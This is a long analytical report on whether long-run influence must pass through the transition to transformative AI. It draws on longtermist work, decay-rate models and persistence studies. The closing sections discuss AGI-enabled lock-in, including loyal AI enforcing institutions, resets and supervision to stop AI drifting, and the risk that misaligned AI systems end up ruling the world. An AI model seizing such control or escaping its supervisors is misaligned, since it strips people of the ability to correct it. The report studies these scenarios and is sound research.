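# The AI transition as a bottleneck for influence on the long-run future

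## The claim that early influence must pass through the AI transition

Proponents of the bottleneck argument hold that most of what people do loses its influence within decades or centuries, that advanced artificial intelligence may transform the world before today's actions lose theirs, and that some features of the world may hardly change after that. If they are right, people who want to affect the distant future must do so mainly by affecting the circumstances in which advanced AI arrives. The argument is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. There it serves as a reason to move money and careers out of fields such as farm animal welfare and nuclear security and into work on AI.

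The argument draws on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is one of the main moral tasks of the present. The usual case for longtermism starts from the number of people who may live in the future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) note in *AGI and lock-in* that life on Earth could last for millions of years and life in space perhaps for trillions, so people alive today may be a tiny fraction of all who will ever live. If people's welfare matters equally no matter when they live, even a slight improvement to the whole of that future would outweigh most of what anyone can achieve in the present. But the case also requires that people alive now can bring about such an improvement and have some reason to expect that their actions will do so.

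Washing out threatens that step. An action washes out when its effects fade until the expected future is the same as it would have been without the action. A parliament that bans a pesticide changes the next decade of farming. But then a better product replaces the pesticide anyway, or a later parliament repeals the ban, and after a century it is hard to name anything that is different because of the ban. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that nobody can be justified in believing that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion years from now. One of his arguments does not rely on gradual fading. An action has some chance, however small, of having infinitely many unpredictable good and bad effects, and a finite effect makes no difference to a sum that includes those.

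The funder Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition covers any AI with that effect, however it works. Much of the literature instead discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. The AI transition is the period from the arrival of transformative AI until the changes it causes are largely complete. The conditions at arrival are the state of the world when that period begins, including who leads, what AI systems aim at, which laws and institutions are in place, and who owns what.

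*Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on how lock-in might come about, uses the term to mean that some feature of the world becomes stable for centuries or longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it more exactly, in terms of uncertainty. A feature is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Lock-in in this second sense doesn't require stability. For example, if either the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI, the form of government may keep changing for ages, so nothing is stable, but the event that settled which country leads may have ruled out many long-run outcomes that were previously possible.

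*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) is an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition. Because no sharp line divides lock-in from milder forms of lasting influence, the essay uses a broader concept, which it calls persistent path-dependence. This covers effects that could easily not have occurred, last for a large part of civilisation's life and predictably change civilisation's expected value. The change must be predictable because even an effect that lasts a million years gives nobody a reason to act if nobody can tell whether it is good or bad. Philosophers call someone "clueless" about an action if they have no adequate grounds to judge whether its total effects are good or bad.

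### The argument in premises

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The influence of an action normally fades with time.
2. Transformative AI may arrive before the influence of present actions has faded.
3. After the AI transition, some important features of the world may stop changing, or change far more slowly.
4. So present actions matter in the long run mainly through the conditions at arrival.

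MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but denies that the flux must continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in a slot. The premise about timing is also modest. It requires a fair chance that transformative AI arrives while today's influence still lasts, but not a confident date, which there is not enough evidence to give, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

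The argument depends more on the premise that change may stop. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend this premise only as a claim about feasibility. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, but they mostly leave aside whether anyone would want to. MacAskill goes further and thinks it reasonably likely that events within present lifetimes will have effects that last this way.

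An example from his Forethought essay illustrates how the premises fit together. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted about two and a half centuries in altered but recognisable form. If the United States now develops superintelligence first, and AI-enforced institutions built on those values shape the order that follows, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked, even though they knew nothing about computers. But this requires the leading power to still hold those values when the transition begins. If the values had died out in 1900, or flourished only in a country with little power in the 2030s, the founders would have had little long-run influence.

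The word "mainly" in the conclusion covers two different claims. On the strong bottleneck claim, present actions affect what happens after the transition only by changing how the transition goes. On the weak bottleneck claim, changing how the transition goes is the largest part of their long-run effect, but not all of it. Both claims allow that an action can also do good before the transition. Curing a child of malaria this year is worth doing whatever happens in 2050, and averting a nuclear war before the transition matters to everyone the war would have killed.

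Neither claim settles what people should work on. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, reconstructs the popular version of the argument. The argument starts from the premise that the AI revolution is "a bottleneck through which the value of the future flows", and that other causes have no significant effect of their own. This supposedly means that the only effective thing to do is to make the revolution go well. A further premise is that only direct work on AI safety, alignment and the like can do that. Rethink Priorities rejects both premises. Campaigns on behalf of animals, for instance, may affect the values that AI systems acquire from their training data. If so, they are one way to make the transition go well, and a person could hold the strong bottleneck claim and still give to animal advocacy.

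A commenter on the essay suggested the milder thesis that transformative AI removes perhaps 50 to 90 per cent of the expected value of work on other causes. Rethink Priorities was unwilling to apply any general discount. AI might make some problems worse, or raise the stakes of decisions people are making now, which would make work on those problems more valuable.

### Aird's question and Cotra's answer

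One of the most careful statements of the strong claim came from someone who doubted it, during a question-and-answer session with Ajeya Cotra on the Effective Altruism Forum at the start of February 2021. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and a few months earlier she had published a draft report on when transformative AI was likely to arrive. Michael Aird, another researcher in the movement, asked her whether work done before transformative AI predictably affects the world afterwards, other than through its effects on the world before or through how the transition goes.

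Aird gave an example in which transformative AI arrives in 2050 and the transition is basically done by 2060. He asked whether work on improving how institutions make decisions could be useful for what happens from 2060 onwards, beyond the obvious benefits of lowering the risk of catastrophe before 2060 or helping the transition go well.

Aird thought that some people in effective altruism were implicitly assuming that the expected moral value of a present action depends entirely on its effects before transformative AI and its effects on how that AI is developed and deployed. On this view, better institutions or a lower risk of war would be good in the years up to 2060, but would have no even slightly predictable effect on institutions or wars after that. He saw two possible reasons for this belief. The later effects might be entirely unpredictable, or the AI transition might cause so much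 upheaval that they come to nothing.

Aird pointed out that the belief does not follow from the definition of transformative AI. The definition compares AI's effects with those of the industrial revolution, among others, and some countries, religions, ideologies and political systems existed before the industrial revolution and for decades or centuries after it. Some people who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before industrialisation probably benefited the industrial world, and not only by changing how industrialisation went. They could also have foreseen that benefit. Aird conceded that knowing when and where industrialisation would happen would have helped these campaigners, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful. That concession fits the weak claim well, since a transition can multiply the value of some earlier influence without being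 the only way to affect the future.

Cotra said that she had not thought about the matter very deeply. She thought the most compelling reason to expect an effect to last predictably beyond several hundred years was the possibility of lock-in technology, which would let people pass on values and preferences far more stably than they can today. Her example was a space probe that carries instructions for creating a kind of digital life its makers value, with error correction to prevent drift. Transformative AI would probably speed up research into such technology, so people may believe that lock-in will become possible very soon after transformative AI arrives. This could be why they act as if they could affect nothing beyond that point.

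On Cotra's account, the transition need not end any earlier influence. Influence that still exists when lock-in technology appears could become fixed along with the rest of the world, and influence that would have died out by 2300 anyway would not have mattered in the long run. Her reason therefore supports the weak claim more readily than the strong one. It supports the strong claim only if lock-in follows the transition so closely that earlier actions have no time to affect lock-in independently of the transition. If the transition ended in 2060 and lock-in came in 2100, an institution that had survived from the 2040s would have forty years to influence what becomes permanent. Aird replied that her view basically matched his own, but complained that others treated a probably true claim as certain.

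Will Aldred made the same assumption in a later forum post, arguing that nuclear risk matters less if transformative AI is near. If the yearly risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5 per cent and each year is independent of the others, the total risk is 22 per cent over 50 years (1 − 0.995^50) and 7 per cent over 15 years. So if transformative AI is 15 years away rather than 50, people working to prevent nuclear war before it arrives have about a third as much risk to reduce. The arithmetic is correct, but stopping the count when AI arrives depends on Aldred's separate assumption that the world will be "a different ball game" from then on.

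Aird judged it at least 50 per cent likely that this assumption is at least roughly true, but denied that it is 99 per cent likely to be almost entirely true. These figures set a minimum probability for something like the weak claim and a maximum for something like the strong claim, so they exclude only the extremes. They were enough to support his point that people setting priorities should give some weight to the chance that the assumption is wrong.

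People still base their plans on the strong claim. *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, an essay for readers who prioritize reducing extreme suffering, lists a drawback of working on the pre-transition world: the effects "will likely not last post-transition". It adds an important caveat about early victories that win allies or set cultural precedents. But these victories are consistent with the strong claim if their value comes from changing how the transition goes.

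### How the claim could be more than a truism

There is a reading on which the bottleneck claim is true and empty. Whatever an action taken today does to the world of the year 3000, it does through the world as it stands in 2040, and equally through the world as it stands next Tuesday. A theorem of information theory captures this. Write A for the action, C for the complete state of the world at some later moment and F for the far future. Since C is complete, A can affect F only by way of C, and the three form what mathematicians call a Markov chain: to someone who knows C, learning A is no further help in predicting F. The data-processing inequality then holds:

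I(A; F) ≤ I(A; C)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The far future cannot contain more information about the action than the world did at the moment in between, so information lost by then cannot be recovered. If the world of 2040 contains no information about an action, the far future is statistically independent of that action, and the future's expected value is the same whether or not anyone acts. The action would then have washed out completely. (Equal expected value does not imply independence, because an action can leave many traces in the future without making it better or worse in expectation.) But C can be the state of the world on any date in between, so the theorem applies to the arrival of AI no differently than to any other moment.

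Aird was asking about something much narrower than C. How the transition goes is only a partial description of the world, covering such things as which country or company leads and what the most powerful systems aim at. An action may therefore affect the far future without affecting how the transition goes, as when a legal tradition survives the transition without having altered the course of AI. The strong claim is that all early influence on the far future passes through how the transition goes, and the weak claim is that most of it does. The phrase "conditions at arrival" in the argument's conclusion can also be read broadly or narrowly. If the conditions include every law, habit and belief then in existence, the conclusion is a truism. It has content if a few of those conditions account for most of the influence.

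The data-processing inequality also allows information to last undiminished, so it gives no rate of fading. A sharper version does. Theorists of machine learning use it for algorithms that add random noise at every step: in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) it serves to describe decay over time, and *Characterizing Dependence of Samples along the Langevin Dynamics and Algorithms* (2024) contains a step-by-step form. Adapted to the present case, with X(n) for the state of the world in year n, it is:

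I(A; X(n+1)) ≤ η(n) × I(A; X(n))

The contraction coefficient, η(n), lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from one step to the next. The smaller it is, the faster information is lost. The product of the coefficients for all the steps is an upper limit on the share of the original information that remains at the end, so a coefficient near 1 allows influence to survive but does not guarantee it. Human history is very different from a noisy algorithm, but under this formula the years of the AI transition would stand out only if their coefficients differed from those of other years.

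Suppose the decay rate, the yearly probability that something cancels the difference an action made, is 2 per cent for ever. The chance that the difference is still there after 1,000 years is 0.98^1000, about one in 600 million, and year 20 matters no more than year 19 or 21. Now suppose instead that transformative AI arrives in year 20 and the rate drops at once to 0.01 per cent. The difference has a 67 per cent chance of lasting until year 20 and then a 91 per cent chance of lasting the other 980 years, or about 60 per cent overall. The transition can also matter more than other years because it destroys earlier influence. Let q, the surviving share, be the fraction of an earlier influence that remains after the transition (negative if the transition on balance reverses the influence). If q is 0.01, the 60 per cent falls to 0.6 per cent.

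A drop in the decay rate and a low q have very different implications for what to do now. If the decay rate drops and q is high, any influence that still exists when the transition arrives tends to last, even if it has nothing to do with AI. A well-established law on animal welfare may then be as good a way to influence the long-run future as a treaty on AI. This supports at most the weak claim. The strong claim is nearly true only if q is close to zero for everything except influence on the transition itself. Even then, it is a useful guide to shaping the far future only if the decay rate also drops, because otherwise the effects of influencing the transition would fade too.

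The figures are also based on the assumption that the transition is a single step, which it may not be. Rethink Priorities expects many events spread over time and space, with effects that depend on the setting. It cites Bertrand Russell's 1951 forecast that, barring something quite unforeseeable, nuclear weapons would bring the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government before the end of the century. None of these happened, and conventional arms, diplomacy and treaties from before the bomb continued to matter even in war, the field it changed most. One failed forecast is weak evidence about AI. Still, the longer and more uneven the transition is, the less sharply the decay rate changes, and the less reason there is to single out the transition's beginning as the point through which influence must pass.

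## How influence decays before the transition and what the arrival date changes

Whether the transition matters more than other years depends on how fast influence fades before and after it. Christian Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models this fading for a $1 million charitable grant. If a philanthropist gives the money to vitamin A supplements in poor countries, it saves about 333 lives, which Tarsney counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. If it goes to research on pandemic risks, it slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. Tarsney asks how slowly the second grant's influence must fade for it to do more good in expectation than the first.

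### Tarsney's model

In the model, influence ends when an "exogenous nullifying event" occurs, after which what the grant achieved no longer matters, even in expectation. A negative event destroys what the grant preserved, as when a later war wipes out the civilisation the research had saved. A positive event brings about the same result without the grant, as when humanity dies out but another intelligent species evolves on Earth. Repeal of the pesticide ban would count as a negative event, and a better product as a positive one. "Exogenous" means only that the philanthropist's choice does not affect how likely these events are.

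In simplified notation, the expected value of the pandemic grant is:

EV = p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the amount by which the grant raises the probability that civilisation exists at the start of the far future, which Tarsney places a thousand years from now. V(t) is how much better a world with a civilisation is than one without, t years after that date. The rate r is the expected number of nullifying events per year, and e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by year t. If r is 0.0001, any difference the grant makes has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. The integral adds up V(t) over all years, with each year's value multiplied by e^(−rt).

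In one version of the model, people never leave the solar system and V stays constant. In the other, they settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so V grows roughly with the cube of time. With settlement, the pandemic grant wins if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. Without settlement, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years.

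The thresholds are so far apart because the integral depends on r differently in the two versions. With constant V, it is close to V/r, so a tenfold fall in r makes the grant ten times as valuable. With cubic growth, it is roughly proportional to 1/r^4, so the same fall makes the grant about ten thousand times as valuable. Under cubic growth, lowering r from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand therefore raises the grant's value from 3.3 times that of the supplements to about 33,000 times.

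Both thresholds also depend on p, which Tarsney deliberately sets very low. He assumes that if humanity spent a thousand years working only on its own survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is one in fifty trillion. If p is instead one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the grant is the better option without space settlement as long as r is below about 0.006.

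Preventing extinction is a favourable case for lasting influence. Tarsney expects r to be higher for attempts to reform institutions or change social values, because later generations can easily undo such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. If a law has a 1 per cent chance each year of being repealed or becoming redundant, that rate is far above both of his original thresholds. If the rate holds for ever, the law will have almost no influence on the far future. On the bottleneck argument, the law could still have a lasting influence, because it may only have to survive a few decades at 1 per cent before the rate drops.

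The model allows for such a drop because r is constant only after the first thousand years. Elliott Thornley notes in a *Summary* of the paper that this makes the model compatible with the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of existential catastrophe is likely to decline in the near future. Tarsney is wary of assuming that risk will keep falling, because most of today's greatest dangers were unimaginable a hundred years ago and new technology may create others.

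The thousand-year gap also drew an objection from Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, in a 2022 critique of an earlier draft. They complained that the model assumes an effect has already lasted a thousand years before it starts to count fading, an assumption that a sceptic about lasting effects would reject. p does cover those years, since it measures the difference the grant makes at the end of them. But Tarsney derives p from a share of the world's labour and a guess about what all that labour could achieve, without using a yearly rate of fading. This omission matters more for laws than for extinction. At a fading rate of 1 per cent a year, only about one law in 23,000 would still make a difference after a thousand years. An AI transition in this century would fall entirely within the period that the model compresses into p.

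Tarsney points out in a footnote that a constant decay rate can also appear to fall when its true value is unknown. Suppose an institution's influence is equally likely to decay at 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. At first the best estimate is about 0.5 per cent. If the influence survives for 500 years, the lower rate becomes far more probable and the estimate drops below 0.02 per cent, although nothing about the institution has changed. A very old constitution or religion may therefore have good prospects of remaining influential even if no transition slows the decay.

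Some influence may not fade in expectation. Tarsney describes a society whose moral values drift at random, improving or worsening by one step with equal probability in each period. Someone who moves that society one step forward raises its expected position by one step at every later time, even as its values keep drifting. This effect would fade in expectation only if something pulled the society's values back towards where they would otherwise have been. Tarsney leaves such cases out of his model, but they show that whether influence washes out is an empirical question about how societies change and cannot be inferred from the passage of time alone.

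### What economic history can supply

Persistence studies, in which economists measure the present effects of institutions that ended long ago, seem a natural place to look for a decay rate. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Melissa Dell (2010) examined the mita, a system of forced mining labour in Peru and Bolivia between 1573 and 1812. According to MIT News, it took about 3 per cent of Peru's adult men in any given year. Dell used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing present-day conditions on either side of the boundary between communities that had to send men and those that did not. She concentrated on an area where communities on both sides grew the same crops and had the same ethnic composition.

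Dell found that the mita lowers household consumption in the affected districts today by around 25 per cent and raises the share of children with stunted growth by around 6 percentage points. She used records from the Spanish Empire and the Peruvian Republic to trace how the effect lasted. Mita districts had fewer large landowners and less education, and they still have poorer road connections. If Dell is right, an institution can affect what people eat two centuries after it was abolished, even though a republic has replaced the empire that ran it. This is good evidence against the view that all influence fades within decades.

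But the result doesn't give a decay rate. Calculating one requires measurements of the same effect on at least two dates, and Dell's headline figures describe only the present. If the mita had already lowered consumption by 25 per cent in 1812, its effect has not faded since. If it had lowered consumption by 50 per cent, the effect has halved in about 200 years, an average decline of 0.35 per cent a year. If the figure was only 10 per cent, the effect has grown. Even two measurements would give only an average, since an effect that halved over two centuries might have done so in the first twenty years and then stayed the same.

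Selection bias can also make effects look more persistent than they are. If 1,000 colonial institutions each had an effect with a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every year, about 134 of the effects would remain after 200 years. An economist who studied only those would find persistence everywhere and may conclude that such effects hardly fade, although 87 per cent of them had vanished. Few researchers would set out to show that an old tax boundary makes no difference today, and such a result would probably be harder to publish. An unbiased estimate would need a sample of institutions that mattered in their own time, chosen without regard to whether their effects lasted.

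Some of the published effects may not be real. Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals. Nearby places tend to be alike in most respects, so a hundred neighbouring villages provide much less independent evidence than a hundred scattered ones. A statistical test that ignores this can find a strong relation between two unrelated variables. When Kelly ran regressions on artificial data in which both variables were spatially correlated noise, the significance levels were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

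Kelly then put such noise into the published studies. In most of them, replacing the historical variable with noise often gave a better fit than the real history had. When noise replaced the modern outcome instead, the historical variable could still "explain" it at high levels of significance. Kelly's slides for *Understanding persistence* (2020) cover 25 studies. Fourteen report results that should arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, and six of those report results that should arise less than once in ten million, which Kelly suspects is too good to be true. A later paper by Conley and Kelly (2024), also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, introduced a new regression procedure and two formal tests for the problem. None of this by itself refutes Dell. Her comparison of neighbours offers some protection against broad regional trends, but villages on the same side of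 a boundary also resemble one another, so the worry remains.

Selection and spurious results make influence look more durable than it is. Persistence studies can make it plausible that some effects fade very slowly, but they do not give a typical rate of decay for the laws, movements and organisations people might support today.

Forecasting research examines how far ahead people can foresee the results of their actions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance five years out, though Tarsney notes that it remained significantly above chance. Friedman and colleagues suggest ten years as a plausible limit for predicting events of broad complexity, and they doubt that anyone can aim at a result a thousand years away. Yet the sceptic in their imaginary dialogue concedes that humanity must survive the next ten years to survive the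 next thousand. Preventing extinction now can therefore affect the distant future without a long forecast. The bottleneck argument extends this reasoning beyond extinction. If some features of the world stop changing soon after AI arrives, a person mainly has to foresee how an action will affect those features by then.

### A model with two decay rates

A simple model can use one rate of decay for influence before the transition and a different rate after it. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

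An action has an effect of size 1 at the start. Until transformative AI arrives in year T, the effect fades at a yearly rate h1, so its expected size at arrival is e^(−h1·T). The transition leaves the surviving share, q, which is positive in the examples below. What remains then fades at the rate h2. The sum over all years is:

total influence = (1 − e^(−h1·T))/h1 + q·e^(−h1·T)/h2

The first term is the influence before arrival, and the second is the influence afterwards. For simplicity, we assume the transition takes no time. Without a transition, the total is 1/h1. Influence is measured in years of the initial effect, so a law that works perfectly for ten years and then lapses has a total influence of 10.

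Suppose an action's effect fades at a rate h1 of 1 per cent a year before the transition, which arrives after T = 15 years. A fraction q = 0.1 of the remaining effect survives the transition and then fades at a rate h2 of one in a million a year. By year 15, the action has had as much influence as about 14 years at full strength, and 86 per cent of the effect remains. The transition reduces this to 8.6 per cent of the original effect, which fades so slowly that it adds the equivalent of about 86,000 years at full strength. Without a transition, the total would have been 100 years.

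How destructive would the transition have to be to cancel this gain? The totals with and without a transition are equal when

q = h2/h1

which in this example is one in ten thousand. The arrival date drops out because only the influence that is left at arrival is at stake. Each unit of it is worth another 1/h1 years if there is no transition and q/h2 years if there is one. Even a transition that erased 99.9 per cent of earlier influence would raise the total from 100 to about 875. An opponent who accepts the two decay rates therefore can't defeat the argument by showing that the transition destroys most earlier influence. It would have to destroy practically all of it.

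Nearly all the gain comes very late. Over the first thousand years, the action has about 99 years' worth of influence with the transition and 100 without it, so someone who cares only about those years has no reason to prefer either case. The model gives every year the same weight. If the population grows, as it does in Tarsney's version with space settlement, later years should count for more.

A total of 86,000 does not necessarily make the action a better use of money than the alternatives, because the total must still be multiplied by the chance that the action works in the first place. In Tarsney's version without space settlement, a rate of one in a million makes the pandemic grant worth only about 1.2 per cent as much as the supplements, because a single grant is so unlikely to prevent extinction.

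The example also takes for granted that decay slows down after the transition. Let L be the probability that it really does, perhaps because new technology makes institutions easier to preserve. Otherwise, whatever survives goes on fading at the old rate. The second term then becomes

q·e^(−h1·T) × (L/h2 + (1 − L)/h1)

If L is 0.1, the total falls to about 8,600, and the break-even value of q rises to about one in a thousand. If q is 0.1 again, the transition increases total influence if L is above roughly 0.0009. A person can therefore think it very likely that the world will stay as changeable as ever and still find that most of an action's expected influence comes after the transition.

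Tarsney worries that reasoning of this kind can become fanatical, meaning that tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide everything. The chance that an effect reaches the transition, survives it whole and then fades slowly is 0.86 × 0.1 × 0.1, or just under 1 per cent. People take chances of that size seriously in ordinary life, as when they buy insurance. But the action may also have had only a small chance of producing the initial effect. As a test, Tarsney suggests cutting off the same amount of probability from the best and worst outcomes of each option and seeing how much has to go before the preferred option changes. In this example, cutting off the best 1 per cent of outcomes removes the whole long-run gain.

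The second term includes influence that never altered how the transition went, so a large value doesn't establish even the weak bottleneck claim. A difference in q between kinds of action would support it. Suppose a rule on how governments supervise AI keeps its full effect through the transition, while an equally important farming law keeps a hundredth. If both otherwise fade at the same rates, the rule has a hundred times as much influence after the transition.

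### When the arrival date matters

A later arrival leaves less influence to pass through the transition, but how much less depends on h1. The table gives total influence for several arrival dates, with q at 0.1 and h2 at one in a million, assuming that decay certainly slows down.

| Years until arrival | Decay of 1 per cent a year before arrival | Decay of 10 per cent a year before arrival |
|---|---|---|
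| 5 | 95,000 | 61,000 |
| 15 | 86,000 | 22,000 |
| 30 | 74,000 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 61,000 | 680 |
| 100 | 37,000 | 15 |
| No transition | 100 | 10 |

The effect of a constitutional right or a university might decay at 1 per cent a year, which means it takes about 69 years to halve. Moving the arrival of AI from year 5 to year 50 reduces such an effect's total influence by about a third, which is little compared with the uncertainty about q and h2. The effect of a press campaign or the appointment of a minister might decay at 10 per cent a year and halve in about seven years, so the same delay reduces its total influence by nearly 99 per cent.

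The date therefore affects what kind of work is worth doing. The durable effect has only about 1.6 times the total influence of the fleeting one if AI arrives in five years, but about 90 times as much if it arrives in fifty. Someone who expects AI very soon can sensibly pay for a campaign that people will have forgotten in twenty years, while someone who expects it around the middle of the century has much more reason to build things that last.

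The first term, an action's influence before AI arrives, changes in the opposite direction. If influence decays at 1 per cent a year, an action has 14 years' worth of influence before arrival if AI comes in year 15, and 39 years' worth if it comes in year 50. Will Aldred's calculation about nuclear war counted only this term. Anyone else who stops counting when AI arrives will likewise find that an early arrival makes most causes less valuable.

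Nobody knows when AI will arrive, and planning for the average of the possible dates underestimates how much of a fading effect will be left. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive after 5 years or after 50, and an effect fades at 10 per cent a year. On average, 31 per cent of the effect will be left at arrival, and almost all of that figure comes from the early date. Using the average date of 27.5 years gives only 6 per cent. For short-lived influence, a modest chance that AI arrives soon can matter more than the most likely date.

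If AI has a constant yearly probability λ of arriving, the chance that an effect lasts until then is approximately λ/(λ + h1). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, assumes a 2 per cent yearly probability that the world leaves its present "epistemic regime", after which historical trends no longer apply. This event is broader than the arrival of transformative AI, since it includes any change so great that people can no longer assess what a policy does. But if AI had the same yearly probability of arriving, an effect that fades at 1 per cent a year would have a two-in-three chance of lasting until then, and one that fades at 10 per cent would have a one-in-six chance.

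Answers from a forecasting tournament on existential risk imply a much lower rate, between 0.05 and 0.7 per cent a year. Those answers covered only catastrophes and very rapid economic growth, which is one reason the paper's own assumption is higher. At 0.2 per cent a year, the chances of lasting until arrival fall to one in six for the slower-fading effect and about one in fifty for the faster-fading one.

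In that paper, a higher chance of leaving the present regime reduces the weight on the distant future, because nobody can assess a policy's effects there. In the two-rate model, a higher chance of transition increases that weight, as long as enough influence survives and then fades slowly. Both approaches can use the same estimates of how likely the change is and even of how long effects last, but they differ on whether anyone today can predict those effects.

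## Why influence might stop decaying after the transition

In the two-rate model, nearly all the long-run gain depends on a steep fall in the decay rate after the transition. The model's later rate, one in a million a year, has no historical precedent, since no state or church has lasted even 10,000 years. But Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make such stability technically possible. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but they don't assume superintelligence. They allow that the right kinds of AI may take some time to develop after AGI arrives.

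### Four causes of past instability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four reasons why governments have not lasted, and suggest what might remove each.

| Cause | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government, or something similar with no outside rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | Medicine that ends ageing, or AI systems that do not age |
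| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The end of major inventions, or one coalition too far ahead for any invention to help its rivals |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup, or let it happen | Loyal AI systems in every post the government depends on |

Foreign countries can destabilise a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no freer societies for comparison. No world government has ever existed, but for most of history nobody had the technology to run one, so the lack of past examples is weak evidence about the future.

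The evidence on whether ending ageing would make influence last longer is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Yet an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when cited, indicates that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if ageing ended. Both can be right, because Sandberg is estimating how long a ruler stays in power and Caplan is describing what happens to an ideology when the ruler changes.

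Sandberg's figure also shows how little removing one cause at a time may help. If the causes act independently, their yearly rates add up. Suppose each of the four brings down 1 per cent of regimes a year, so that a regime lasts 25 years on average. Ending ageing raises the average to 33 years, and removing any three causes raises it only to 100. The decay rate after the transition can't be lower than the rate of any remaining cause. In the earlier example, where a tenth of an effect survives the transition, one remaining cause at 0.1 per cent a year would reduce the action's total influence from 86,000 years to 100, the same as with no transition.

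### Storing values and acting on them

An institution that outlives its founders needs a record of their goal, which could be to settle everything by democratic vote, to enforce a ban on certain weapons, or to do whatever a particular group would have wanted. Writing gave the people who wrote the Bible far more lasting influence than earlier people had, but they recorded too little of their beliefs for anyone to work out what they would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds instead. A whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of someone's brain, could give that person's opinion on a new case. If emulation isn't available, an AI system could spend a long time discussing with the founders how their goal applies to awkward cases, and then serve as the record.

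Digital records can last because machines can compare copies and correct the faulty ones. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption each year, copies fail independently, and a machine restores the majority value every year. The majority is then wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, about once in 100,000 years with five, and about once in three million years with seven. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added, while the storage required grows only in proportion to their number. Storing the digit for a billion years instead of a million gives errors a thousand times as many chances to occur, but four or five more copies make up for that. Even a record of a quadrillion digits would need only about twenty more copies than a single digit, and modern error-correcting codes are much more efficient than plain copying.

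Computation can be protected in much the same way. Several machines perform each part of a calculation, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next part. To keep the overall error rate constant as the number of operations w grows, the amount of hardware only needs to grow in proportion to log(w).

Error correction depends on errors being independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the copies must be far apart, and something must replace each one that fails. Finnveden pointed out in reply to a reader that error correction would not save a hard drive left untouched for a billion years if the whole drive lost its magnetism. A long-lived record therefore needs either a medium that does not age or an institution that keeps renewing it.

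A perfect record is useless if officials ignore it. Institutions today have to rely on people, who also want status and safety for themselves, but AGI could do every job an institution needs to survive. That would require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Nobody has solved it yet, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires only an easier version. The systems would not have to be more capable than humans. They would not have to compete with unaligned AI either, because a dominant institution could ban it and then spend as long as necessary checking its own systems with slow, expensive methods. And their values would only have to be close to the founders', since even an imperfect match might preserve more of those values than endless handovers between human generations.

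But the easier version is available only to an institution that already dominates. A government or company that has to use AI to win that position must align its systems while rivals are still competing with it, and may lose its lead if it uses slow methods. If alignment fails, misaligned AI systems will, in their view, more likely end up ruling the world than leave it open to change. The future might then be stable but contain little of what people had valued.

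### Keeping the systems from drifting

Error correction ensures that a machine stores data and runs programs correctly, but a program can run correctly and still arrive at new goals. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its methods. If its goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, like a formula for ranking outcomes, its owners could preserve them by copying a file. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which experience can alter, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can't rule out that AGI will be similar. Goals also depend on concepts. A system told to protect democracy will behave differently if its idea of who counts as a voter changes, even if its instructions don't.

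Their main remedy is to give the most power to the systems that have changed the least. An institution could often reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to judge the case. MacAskill's Forethought essay compares this to Americans conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the constitution. Because a summary of the facts can slant a judgment, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the case. Work that takes years of accumulated experience could go to systems supervised by others that know less about the details but can stop anything catastrophic.

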